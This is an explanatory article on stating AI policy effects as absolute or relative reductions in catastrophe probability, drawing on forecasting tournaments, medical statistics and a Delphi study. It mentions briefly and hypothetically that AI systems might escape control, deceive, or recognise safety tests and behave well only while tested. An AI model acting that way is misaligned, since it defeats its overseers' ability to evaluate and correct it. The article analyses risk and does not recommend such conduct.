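# Absolute and relative reductions in AI catastrophe probability: how experts state policy effects and what decisions need

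## What do absolute and relative reductions in catastrophe probability mean?

Researchers and forecasters often express the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as the probability that it causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, by a given date. Policies such as compulsory safety testing of new systems aim to lower that probability. Experts can state a policy's effect as an absolute reduction, which is the probability without the policy minus the probability with it, or as a relative reduction, which is the share of the original probability that the policy removes. The choice matters because experts' starting estimates of AI risk differ widely. If those estimates were about the same, anyone could convert one figure into the other.

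Suppose two experts both say that a policy would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The first expects the chance to fall from 20% to 10%, and the second expects it to fall from 0.12% to 0.06%. (The halving is invented, but the 20% and 0.12% are the medians of two groups of forecasters who debated each other for two months in 2023.) Out of 10,000 possible futures, the policy would prevent a catastrophe in 1,000 according to the first expert and in only six according to the second, so it isn't obvious whether the two agree about its effect.

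### The measures and their formulas

Absolute and relative reductions are both defined using two probabilities. Baseline risk, p₀, is the probability a person gives to the catastrophe by a stated date if nobody adopts the policy. Residual risk, p₁, is the probability they give for the same date with the policy in place.

| Measure | Formula | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | p₀ | 20% | 0.12% |
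| Residual risk | p₁ | 10% | 0.06% |
| Absolute reduction | p₀ − p₁ | 10 pp | 0.06 pp |
| Relative reduction | (p₀ − p₁) / p₀ | 50% | 50% |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)] | 0.444 | 0.4997 |

Absolute reductions are measured in percentage points (pp), the difference between two percentages. They need a separate unit because "cuts the risk by 10%" is ambiguous. For the first expert, it could mean a fall from 20% to either 10% or 18%. For the second, it can only mean a relative reduction, since no policy can take 10 percentage points off a risk of 0.12%.

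The relative reduction is 1 minus the risk ratio, so a policy that removes 30% of the risk has a risk ratio of 0.7. If the ratio is above 1, the policy increases the risk, and the absolute and relative reductions are both negative.

What links the two kinds of reduction is a multiplication:

absolute reduction = baseline risk × relative reduction

Both experts expect the policy to halve the risk, but their baselines of 20% and 0.12% differ by a factor of about 167, so their estimates of the absolute reduction differ by the same factor. If they had instead agreed that the policy removes 0.06 percentage points, the relative reduction would be 0.3% for the first expert and 50% for the second. Because their baselines differ, they can't agree on both measures unless they think the policy has no effect. Even after the policy, the first expert's estimate of the risk is 10%, about 83 times the second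 expert's estimate without it.

The odds ratio is the later odds divided by the earlier odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% risk is odds of one to four, or 0.25, and a 10% risk is odds of one to nine, or 0.111, so the first expert's odds ratio is 0.444. The second expert's is 0.4997, almost the same as the risk ratio, because at such low probabilities 1 − p is so close to 1 that odds and probability are nearly equal. The two ratios differ much more at high baselines. For somebody who starts at 80%, halving the risk gives an odds ratio of 0.167.

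Odds ratios have a symmetry that risk ratios lack. If we count survival instead of catastrophe, the first expert's odds ratio becomes its reciprocal, changing from 0.444 to 2.25. The two experts' risk ratios match when they count catastrophes, because both expect the probability to halve, but they differ when the experts count survival. The first expert then expects a rise from 80% to 90%, a relative improvement of an eighth, while the second expects a rise from 99.88% to 99.94%, a relative improvement of less than a thousandth.

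Baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if nobody adopts the policy, but most published probabilities don't include this condition. The forecaster has already averaged over futures in which governments act and futures in which they don't. Suppose the first expert's 20% is such an average, and the expert thinks the policy has an even chance of adoption. If the policy halves the risk, 20% is the average of the baseline p₀ and half of p₀, so the baseline is 26.7% and the residual risk is 13.3%. The absolute reduction is then 13.3 percentage points instead of 10, though the relative reduction is still 50%. To learn the baseline, a researcher has to ask for a conditional forecast, which is a probability that assumes some event or policy does or does not occur.

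### How far apart the baselines are

Public estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe span nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio at 20%, and others close to zero. It adds that many experts name no timeframe and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader. Survey questions can also lack a timeframe. In 2023, about 1,300 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no end date specified. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard University that was asked an adapted version of the question. The audience was self-selected, and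 the wording and answer format had changed, so the difference in means is weak evidence of which group is more worried.

Structured elicitation, in which researchers get people to state their beliefs as numbers under a common procedure, removes the part of the spread that comes from people talking about different things. The largest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They forecast, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another over four stages. Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay for accuracy, so on the long-run questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting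 what the others would forecast. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians, where "catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
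| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability is about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100 and nearly six times for catastrophe. The size of the disagreement depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. For extinction by 2030, the two groups differ by a factor of 200 but by only 0.02 percentage points. For extinction by 2100, the ratio is much smaller, but the difference is larger, at 2.6 points.

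These medians deserve some caution. The tournament had only about 30 AI experts, and its experts as a whole were not a random sample of their fields. According to comments beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. The smallest numbers are the least reliable. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and members of the public gave far lower figures when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages.

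Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with money on offer for good arguments, left both sides about where they had started. The participants had dozens of other questions to get through, so they might never have really engaged with each other. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration on AI alone, in which 22 participants worked together to find out why they disagreed. The eleven in the sceptical group, nine of them superforecasters, had all put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven in the concerned group were mostly AI safety researchers whom the organisers expected to say more than 10%.

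The outcome this time was "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The collapse had to start before 2100 and keep either world output under $1 trillion a year or the population under one million for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary; these are the baselines of the two experts above. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close about 5% of the gap between the groups.

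The tournament's factor of eight is a better guide to the typical gap between two experts than the factor of 167, which comes from people chosen because they disagreed. But the factor of eight compares group medians, so it leaves out the variation within each group, which can be enormous. In Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the sceptics' final forecasts range from 0.0001% to 2%, a wider spread, as a ratio, than the one between the two groups. The concerned group's forecasts range from 2.4% to 55%, so its lowest forecast is close to the highest sceptic's.

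The forecasting record so far gives no good reason to reject either the experts' or the superforecasters' baseline. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled, all of them short-run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. The experts did better on AI. Across four AI benchmarks, they had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, against 9.7% for the superforecasters, though both groups had expected slower progress. This is little reason to prefer the experts' higher baselines, because accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about risk by 2100, and predicting whether AI will kill people takes more than knowing how fast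 it improves.

These probabilities are meaningful only with a stated outcome, a date and an assumption about what else governments and companies will do. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked the same 22 people about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians became 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. When they asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including a severe fall in human wellbeing, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30%, which narrowed the gap to 10 percentage points. The forecasts also already account for expected policy. Six concerned participants lowered their numbers during the project, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to respond to the risk. One went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation in the EU and the US. An evaluator who then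 credits a new law with removing a share of the original 21% may count some of that reduction twice. The forecasts depend on assumptions about the technology too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 a panel of AI experts gave a median chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100 of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A policy that halves the risk in either case would remove 1 percentage point if progress is slow and 5 if it is rapid.

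## Should one policy remove the same proportion of a large risk and a small one?

Assuming that a policy would halve both a 20% risk and a 0.12% risk means assuming that its relative effect doesn't depend on the size of the risk, which could be false. The policy might instead divide the odds of catastrophe by a fixed number, or raise the chance of survival by a fixed proportion. These patterns imply very different absolute reductions when the baseline risk is high. Which pattern is right depends on how a catastrophe would happen and which part of that process the policy changes.

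### When the risk ratio stays constant

Imagine every future that could follow if nobody adopts the policy. The catastrophic ones have a total probability of p₀. Let s be the share of that probability belonging to futures in which the policy would have prevented the catastrophe. If the policy never causes a catastrophe that wouldn't otherwise have happened, then

p₁ = p₀ × (1 − s)

and the risk ratio is 1 − s. Two people with different baselines should therefore give the same risk ratio if they agree about s, and different ones if they don't. Suppose that a third of catastrophes would start with the theft of an AI model, that these would not otherwise have happened, and that a security law would stop every theft. The law then removes 10 percentage points from a risk of 30% and 0.1 points from a risk of 0.3%, which is a third in both cases.

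The formula needs another term if the policy can backfire. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, work out the equivalent for a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms others. If h is the share of otherwise safe futures that the policy makes catastrophic, then

p₁ = p₀ × (1 − s) + (1 − p₀) × h

Suppose a testing law would prevent half of all catastrophes but has a one in a thousand chance of causing one in a future that would otherwise have been safe, perhaps by driving developers to a country with weaker rules. Two people who agree on these effects can still have reason to disagree about passing the law, because they start from different estimates of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 20% without the law expects the law to reduce it to 10.08%, which is still almost a halving, while someone who puts it at 0.12% expects the law to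 raise it to 0.16%.

Even a policy that never backfires can have a different risk ratio at different baselines if there are several routes to catastrophe. Suppose the routes are independent, so that whether one leads to catastrophe has no bearing on the others. Humanity survives only if every route fails, so with n routes of probability q₁ to qₙ,

p₀ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

If there is only one route to catastrophe, with a probability of 10%, a policy that halves that probability halves the total risk. If there are ten independent routes at 30% each, the total risk is 97.2%, and halving the probability of one route lowers it only to 96.6%. The policy makes a difference only where that route would lead to catastrophe and the other nine would not. Without the policy, the probability of this is 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or 1.2%, and the policy halves it.

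The relative reduction has fallen from 50% to 0.6%, partly because the policy now addresses only one route in ten and partly because the routes overlap. Ten routes at 0.1% each hardly overlap, so they add up to a risk of about 1%, and halving one removes 5% of it. Overlap accounts for the rest of the drop, from 5% to 0.6%. Overlap also weakens a policy that halves all ten routes. If each starts at 0.1%, the total risk halves, but if each starts at 30%, the total falls only from 97.2% to 80.3%.

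A policy that acts on one independent route to catastrophe raises the overall chance of survival by the same proportion however many other routes there are. Halving a 30% route raises the chance of getting past it from 70% to 85%, which multiplies the overall chance of survival by about 1.21. The other routes don't change this ratio because they multiply the chance of survival by the same amount with or without the policy. If the policy instead acts on something that every route needs, it removes the same proportion of the total risk whether that risk is large or small. For example, a treaty with an even chance of stopping anyone from building the dangerous systems would halve the risk whether there was one route or ten.

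### Three ways to carry an effect to another baseline

The table compares three effects that are similar at a baseline of 20%: halving the risk, halving the odds, and raising the chance of survival by an eighth (for example, from 80% to 90%). Each entry is the absolute reduction in risk.

| Baseline risk | Risk halves | Odds halve | Survival rises by an eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.06 pp | 0.06 pp | impossible |
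| 1% | 0.50 pp | 0.50 pp | impossible |
| 20% | 10.0 pp | 8.9 pp | 10.0 pp |
| 90% | 45.0 pp | 8.2 pp | 1.3 pp |
| 99% | 49.5 pp | 1.0 pp | 0.1 pp |

The impossible entries are those with a baseline below 11.1%, where the probability of survival would have to exceed 100%. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% can't also believe that a single route to catastrophe is more likely than that, so they can't credit a policy with closing such a route.

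Whether a policy halves the risk or the odds hardly matters at baselines up to about 20%, but at 99% halving the risk removes about 50 percentage points and halving the odds removes only about one. The choice between a constant risk ratio and a constant odds ratio therefore matters little for most of the forecasters in the 2023 debate, but it is crucial for somebody like Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99.9%.

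The odds column follows from a short calculation. Halving the odds p/(1 − p) and converting back to a probability gives p/(2 − p), so the absolute reduction is

p − p/(2 − p) = p(1 − p)/(2 − p)

Halving the odds of a catastrophe with probability p lowers that probability by p(1 − p)/(2 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. Setting the derivative of this reduction to zero gives p² − 4p + 2 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is p = 2 − √2, or about 58.6%. Halving the odds from that baseline lowers the risk to 41.4%, and this fall of 17.2 percentage points is the largest from any baseline.

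A constant odds ratio makes sense if the factors that affect safety add up. Let m be the total of everything that favours survival minus the total of everything that threatens it, and suppose the probability of catastrophe is 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is a logistic (S-shaped) curve. The odds of catastrophe are then e⁻ᵐ. A policy that adds a fixed amount to m divides the odds by the same number at every baseline, but it changes the probability by very little when the baseline is near 0 or 1.

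In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who considers human extinction very likely, proposed measuring progress in log odds of survival, which he called "dignity". On this scale the curve becomes a straight line. With logarithms to base 2, halving the odds of catastrophe always counts as one bit. Going from 99% to 98% and going from 58.6% to 41.4% are each worth about one bit, though the second change removes 17 times as much probability. A reader of the proposal pointed out that people with very different baselines might find it easier to agree that a project is worth one bit than that it cuts the risk by half.

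They could still disagree, because an overall odds ratio also depends on how uncertain a person is about the risk. One person might think AI is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 1% risk, or extremely dangerous, with a 99% risk. Their overall estimate is 50%. If a policy halves the odds in both cases, the risks become 0.5% and 98.0%, and the overall estimate falls only to 49.3%. The overall odds ratio is 0.97, a reduction of about a twentieth of a bit. Another person might also estimate 50%, but because they think the risk really is about even. They would expect the policy to lower the risk to 33.3%, a reduction of one full bit.

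Statisticians call an effect measure collapsible if the effect in a whole population is always a weighted average of the effects in its subgroups. Risk ratios and risk differences are collapsible, but odds ratios aren't. Colnet and colleagues give an invented trial in which the odds ratio is 0.17 both among women and among everyone else, but 0.26 in the two groups together. Because risk ratios are collapsible, a policy that halves the risk in every scenario an expert can think of also halves the expert's overall estimate of the risk.

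### Sheps's argument about the living and the dead

In 1958, the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps discussed the choice between counting deaths and counting survivors in "Shall we count the living or the dead?", an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Counting survivors instead of deaths changes a risk ratio and can change which group appears to benefit more. If a treatment reduces the risk of death from 20% to 10% in one group and from 90% to 60% in another, deaths fall by half in the first group and by a third in the second. But survival rises by an eighth in the first group and quadruples in the second. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* finds such conflicts in real data on deaths from COVID-19 and on bankruptcy after treatment for melanoma.

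Sheps proposed dividing by the number of people "who could have been affected by the factor in question". A treatment that saves lives can only help people who would otherwise have died, so researchers should count deaths and use the ordinary risk ratio. For a harmful exposure, which can only kill people who would otherwise have lived, they should count survivors and use the survival ratio, the chance of survival with the exposure divided by the chance without it.

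Colnet and colleagues borrow an example of a harmful intervention, Russian roulette, from the epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt. Everyone who plays has a one in six chance of being shot, in addition to their risk of dying from something else in the following month. Playing raises the total risk of death from 2% to 18.3% for one person, a risk ratio of 9.2, and from 50% to 58.3% for another, a risk ratio of 1.2. The survival ratio is five sixths for both, because playing reduces each person's chance of surviving the month by one sixth of its original value.

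Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, revived Sheps's argument and set out the conditions under which it works. One of their examples is penicillin, which doctors give to patients with a streptococcal throat infection to prevent rheumatic fever. Penicillin works in a patient who has the right combination of features, such as a susceptible strain of the bacteria and a normal metabolism. The authors call this combination a switch. If 70% of patients have the switch, penicillin prevents 70% of cases and the risk ratio is 0.3. The ratio is the same in another group of patients with a different baseline if three conditions hold:

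- The same proportion of both groups has the switch.
- Penicillin never causes rheumatic fever in anyone.
- Within each group, having the switch is unrelated to a patient's risk without treatment.

The same reasoning changes how doctors should use data from other patients to estimate a patient's risk of a side effect. An Israeli study found that a COVID-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, that risk ratio predicts a risk of 3.2% after vaccination. Huitfeldt and colleagues argue for using the survival ratio instead, which predicts about 1.003%, because the original finding is consistent with the vaccine triggering myocarditis in only 27 people per million. They think this prediction is far more realistic. *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) traces independent rediscoveries of similar ideas in fields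 from entomology to philosophy, and its references include a 1925 paper on the effectiveness of insecticides.

The third condition is the hardest to meet for AI policy, because a policy may work worst in the futures where AI is most dangerous. For example, safety tests might catch most faults in a system that is merely unreliable, but few in one that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Suppose two experts agree that if AI safety turns out to be easy, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and testing would remove 80% of that risk. They also agree that if it turns out to be hard, the risk is 50% and testing would remove 10% of it. They disagree only about whether AI safety will be easy or hard.

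| Probability that safety is hard | Baseline risk | Risk with testing | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 20% | 17.1% | 2.9 pp | 14% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 1.6 pp | 66% |

These experts agree about how testing would perform in either world, but one expects it to remove 14% of the risk and the other 66%. The absolute reductions they expect differ by a factor of less than two. If high baselines generally come from a belief that the problem is hard, assuming a constant risk ratio will overstate how effective policies are under pessimists' beliefs.

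Sheps's rule has another limit that applies to AI. Huitfeldt and colleagues say their case for the risk ratio doesn't extend to deaths from all causes, because few treatments can guarantee that a patient survives everything. Penicillin can prevent rheumatic fever, but the patient may still be hit by a car. "AI catastrophe" is more like death from all causes than like rheumatic fever, since it covers accidents, deliberate misuse and systems that escape control. A law against model theft closes some of these routes and leaves the others open, as in the example with ten routes, where the survival ratio was the constant measure. Sheps's argument therefore strongly supports a constant risk ratio only when the policy acts on a step that nearly every route shares.

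### What medical trials have found

Huitfeldt and colleagues call their argument purely theoretical, but medicine has plenty of data on how effects vary with baseline risk. Drugs for high blood pressure fit a constant risk ratio almost perfectly. In the trial results that Colnet and colleagues use as their main example, untreated patients had a 20% chance of a stroke within five years if they were at moderate risk and a 1.5% chance if they were at mild risk. Treatment multiplied both risks by 0.6, which removed 8 percentage points in the moderate-risk group and 0.6 in the mild-risk group.

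To find out how typical this is, researchers have used meta-analyses, which combine several trials of the same treatment. The trials often have different baselines, so a measure that varies little between them is a good candidate for predicting the effect in a new group. Engels, Schmid and colleagues examined 125 meta-analyses in *Heterogeneity and statistical significance in meta-analysis* (2000). Both risk differences and odds ratios varied between trials, but risk differences usually varied more.

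In *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (2002), the medical statistician Jonathan Deeks reached a similar conclusion from 551 systematic reviews. Risk ratios and odds ratios were more consistent than risk differences, and on average neither was more consistent than the other. Deeks also examined how benefits changed with the baseline in 114 meta-analyses. Where the aim was to prevent a bad outcome, the absolute benefit was greatest in the trials with the highest baselines, as it would be if the risk ratio for that outcome were constant. This result supports Sheps's rule for beneficial treatments and is the nearest thing to a direct test of it.

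The largest comparison covers 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, estimated how much of the variation between trials in each meta-analysis was real rather than chance. The real share was noticeably larger for the risk difference than for the ratios in about 40% of meta-analyses, and noticeably smaller in 10 to 15%. In about 10%, a standard test found significant variation in the risk difference but not in a ratio, and the reverse happened in about 1%.

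There are reasons to doubt the exact figures. The usual tests detect variation in risk differences more readily than variation in odds ratios, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Mori (2025), in *Comment on "Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes"*, found that some of their published counts don't match. For risk ratios, one chart appears to contain 21,776 meta-analyses, while the accompanying table has 37,607. Mori doesn't dispute the direction of the result, which agrees with the two earlier studies. Cochrane's guidance, by Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, still advises against pooling risk differences unless there is a clear reason to expect them to be consistent.

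Researchers disagree more about whether odds ratios are better than risk ratios. In 2020 Suhail Doi and colleagues proposed that medicine replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio, which they consider "portable", meaning that it doesn't depend on baseline risk. They had pooled 140,620 trials from 14,960 meta-analyses and found no relationship between the two. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020) objected in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?* that pooling treatments for unrelated conditions could hide a relationship that exists for each treatment separately. They calculated the correlation between the odds ratio and baseline risk within each of 40,243 meta-analyses, and in nearly half it was above 0.5 or below -0.5. Most of the correlations were negative, so the odds ratio tended to be lower where baseline risk was higher.

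That result is weaker than it looks. Xiao and colleagues included meta-analyses with as few as three trials. Three unrelated pairs of numbers give a rank correlation stronger than 0.5, in either direction, a third of the time, and four pairs do so 42% of the time. Chance also produces negative correlations more often than positive ones. If the untreated patients in a small trial happen to do badly, the trial's baseline risk looks high and its odds ratio is lower, which makes the treatment look unusually good.

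Doi and colleagues defended their position in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), arguing that their critics' own examples show that the risk ratio is misleading. Xiao, Chu and colleagues make the better criticism in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021), which is that Doi's group assumes a model in which the odds ratio is constant and then shows that it is constant in that model. Xiao's group also compared both ratios with baseline risk in 20,198 meta-analyses and concluded that neither is portable everywhere.

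It is mathematically possible for a policy that reduces the chance of catastrophe to have the same risk ratio at every baseline, because any risk can be halved. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) still repeats the mathematical part of the argument for odds ratios, which is that a single risk ratio can't apply at every baseline because probabilities stop at 100%. That limit is a problem only for things that increase risk, since a risk of 60%, for instance, can't be doubled.

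The medical evidence is fairly strong against applying the same percentage-point reduction at different baselines, but it doesn't settle which ratio to apply instead. The choice of ratio matters least at low baselines.

### Different beliefs about one world

Doctors can check whether a risk ratio is constant by counting strokes in groups of patients with different baseline risks. AI experts' baselines are beliefs about the same world, so nobody can compare a world where the risk is 20% with one where it is 0.12%, or test a policy in each. The higher of those baselines is also 167 times the lower one, compared with 13 times in the stroke trials. Medical averages therefore provide little evidence about whether two experts should give the same risk ratio for an AI policy, which depends on why their baselines differ.

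Suppose three things must happen for AI to cause a catastrophe: somebody builds a dangerous system, its developer releases it without noticing the danger, and nobody stops it afterwards. The baseline probability of catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of each step, given the steps before it. Consider a law that requires tests that let through at most 25% of dangerous systems. The table shows its effect for an expert whose baseline is 20% and for two others whose baseline is 0.12%.

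| | Pessimist | Thinks dangerous systems are unlikely | Thinks developers already test well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a dangerous system | 50% | 0.3% | 50% |
| Its developer misses the danger | 50% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Nobody stops it afterwards | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Baseline risk | 20% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Risk with the law | 10% | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The expert who thinks dangerous systems are unlikely disagrees with the pessimist about how dangerous the world is, but they agree about what developers would miss without the law, so both expect it to halve the risk. The expert who thinks developers already test well is as worried as the pessimist about what people will build, but disagrees about testing, which is what the law would change. This expert expects the law to achieve nothing because they think developers' own tests are already much better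 than it requires.

A baseline alone doesn't show which of these disagreements produced it, and the two can occur together. The forecasters in the 2023 debate who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers were beginning to respond. A new policy would add more of the same kind of action, so there is no reason to assume that it would remove the same share of the risk as before.

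## How have AI studies asked about the effect of policies, and what did they find?

Researchers can't tell from an expert's baseline probability how much the expert thinks a policy would achieve, so they have to ask about the policy separately. They can do this in four main ways, which differ in what they then have to calculate from the answers.

### Four question formats

| Format | Sample wording | Direct answer | Left to calculate |
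|---|---|---|---|
| Two probabilities | "What is the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if no country adopts the policy? What is it if the major economies adopt it?" | Baseline and residual risk | Both reductions |
| Multiplier | "By what number would the policy multiply the probability of catastrophe? (0.5 would halve it.)" | Risk ratio, and so the relative reduction | Absolute reduction, which also needs a baseline |
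| Change in percentage points | "By how many percentage points would the policy lower the probability of catastrophe?" | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction, which also needs a baseline |
| Spread over severity levels | "Divide 100 points among these five levels of harm, first without the policy and then with it." | Probability of each level in each scenario | Both reductions, for any level of harm |

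Asking for two probabilities lets a reader calculate every measure, but it works badly when the probabilities are small. A respondent who expects a fall from 0.12% to 0.06% and answers in whole percentages will write zero twice. A multiplier question lets the same person say "half" without settling on 0.12%, but nobody can tell how much probability the policy removes unless the respondent also gives a baseline. Questions about percentage points can produce contradictions. Someone with a baseline of 0.5% might say a policy removes a full point, perhaps because that sounds like the smallest sensible answer.

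Spreading points over levels of harm gives the most detail, but the size of the reduction then depends on which levels the reader counts. Suppose an expert puts 20 points on severe harm and 15 on catastrophic harm without the policy, and 17 and 8 with it. The chance of catastrophe falls by 7 percentage points, or 47%. The chance of harm that is at least severe falls from 35% to 25%, which is a larger absolute reduction (10 percentage points) but a smaller relative one (29%).

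AI researchers have generally asked for probabilities and left readers to work out a policy's effect. In an early attempt in 2023, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research group, held a two-day workshop to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's). Teams of AI specialists and experienced forecasters started from four scenarios for 2030, identified the developments most likely to lead to each, and then forecast some of those developments with and without particular policies.

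One pair of forecasts concerned policies on computer hardware. The median chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% in one case and 68% in the other, a difference of 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the higher figure. To work out the effect on the risk of catastrophe, somebody would also have to estimate how the number of leading developers changes that risk. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as authoritative.

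### Unspecified mitigations and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the severity format with 272 experts from 37 countries. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI pursuing its own goals. Experts gave probabilities only for the risks they knew about, so the number of respondents per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

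According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this for each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks.

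"Catastrophic" had a much lower threshold here than in the 2022 tournament, where it meant the death of more than 10% of humanity. A million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy was enough. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the worst one determined its severity, so an expert could count a purely financial disaster as a catastrophe. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for seven of the risks.

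| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 pp | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 pp | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 pp | 39% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 pp | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 pp | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 pp | 58% |
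| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 5.8 pp | 45% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. "Competitive dynamics" is the danger that a race between developers or states leads them to release unsafe systems. The 17% for misalignment is the sum of the reported 8-point fall and the 9% that remained. The baseline for environmental harm and the mitigated figure for false information come from PPC Land, a trade news site. These two figures are slightly less reliable than the rest because the site's article differs from the paper on which risk experts most often named as their top concern.

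Rounding alone could move some of the relative reductions by about five percentage points, and the limited number of experts adds more uncertainty than that. The 95% confidence interval for the baseline risk is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information, so even the order of the baselines is uncertain.

Saeri and colleagues found the largest absolute reductions in risks with high baselines and offered three explanations. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or organisations may already be working on them. The pattern may also arise partly because higher risks have more room to fall, since a risk of 21.5% can fall by 10 percentage points but a risk of 8% can't. They say their design can't separate these explanations, so a large fall might mean that a risk is easier to reduce or only that it started high.

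The idea that organisations are already working on the risks does not fit easily with the scenarios, because business as usual was supposed to include existing practices. Any measure already in place should therefore lower both probabilities. It could widen the gap between them only if the experts expected organisations to take it further or counted it in the wrong scenario.

Differences in the baselines explain much of the variation in these reductions. If mitigations removed 44% of every risk, roughly the average for the seven in the table, the reductions would range from 5.6 percentage points for false information to 9.5 for dangerous capabilities. For five of the seven, this is within a point of the reported figure. But the risk from competitive dynamics fell by 2.3 points more than this rule predicts, and the risk of environmental harm fell by 2.5 points less. Their baselines are almost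 identical, so they can't explain why one risk fell nearly twice as far as the other. Perhaps the experts think it is easier to restrain a race between developers than to limit the energy use of data centres. Or the 34 people who rated environmental harm may just have happened to be pessimistic about mitigation.

The table is weak evidence that policies remove a constant proportion of risk. Its highest baseline is less than twice its lowest, and over that narrow range the absolute reductions vary about as much as the relative ones. In both columns, the largest figure is about double the smallest.

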